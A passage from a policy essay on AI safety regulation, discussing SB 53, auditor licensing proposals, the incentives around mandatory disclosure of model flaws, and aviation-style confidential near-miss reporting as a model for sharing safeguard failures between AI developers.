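Fixed rules can go out of date quickly in this field. The written virology tests are already too easy for models, and a computing threshold will miss dangerous models as developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computing power. California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem by letting each company write its own framework, but the company can also rewrite it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and SB 53 would have required it only to publish the change and its reasons.

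A separate set of proposals from the Belfer Center is meant to avoid this problem by having the government define the outcomes and licensed private auditors enforce them. The auditors could update their methods without waiting for a new law. But if developers could choose and pay their auditors, some would look for a lenient one, so the government would have to check the auditors as well. According to the same proposals, overreaching rules could harm national security by slowing American medical research and AI development.

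Mandatory disclosure could also spread hazardous information, and a government database of working attacks would be as tempting to thieves as the clearinghouse that Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose. The risk is smaller if companies report only that a flaw exists and whether the repair worked. SB 53 already lets companies remove details from their public documents to protect public safety.

The most difficult objection, which the Frontier Model Forum raised about near misses, is that companies will report less candidly if a report can be used against them. If Amazon's report did lead to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, any company that tells others about a flaw now has to consider whether officials will take a product off the market. As an invented example, suppose companies voluntarily tell rivals about 40 minor flaws a year but none of the five most serious ones. A new law then forces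 them to report those five to a regulator, and nervous lawyers cut the voluntary reports to 20. If the regulator keeps the five to itself, rivals hear about half as many flaws as before. If it passes them on, rivals still hear about fewer flaws, but these include the five most serious. The example suggests that what a regulator does with its reports matters at least as much as whether reporting is compulsory.

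Aviation has a workable compromise between compulsory and voluntary reporting. American airlines must report accidents, while pilots and other staff can describe near misses confidentially to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional mistakes they report promptly. AI law could likewise require reports of actual misuse and serious safeguard failures, and protect voluntary reports of other problems. It would be harder to hide who made a report, though, because only a few companies make the leading models.

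### Whether any of this creates shared safeguards

The existing laws and agreements mainly require each company to document its own safeguards. The EU Code is the clearest exception because it normally involves outside testers, which is a form of sharing. The accord includes a similar commitment but no means of enforcing it. None of the four requires companies to share classifiers, test questions or decisions to ban users.

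Publishing a framework still has some value, because outsiders can notice when a company weakens a commitment and competitors can copy a good procedure. But under these rules, a company reports to its board, a regulator or the public in condensed form. A developer with a weak filter needs other developers to share enough detail for it to fix the filter.

The AI Office or CAISI could pass on reports of serious flaws as private, anonymous warnings, much as the June order's clearinghouse is meant to do for software.
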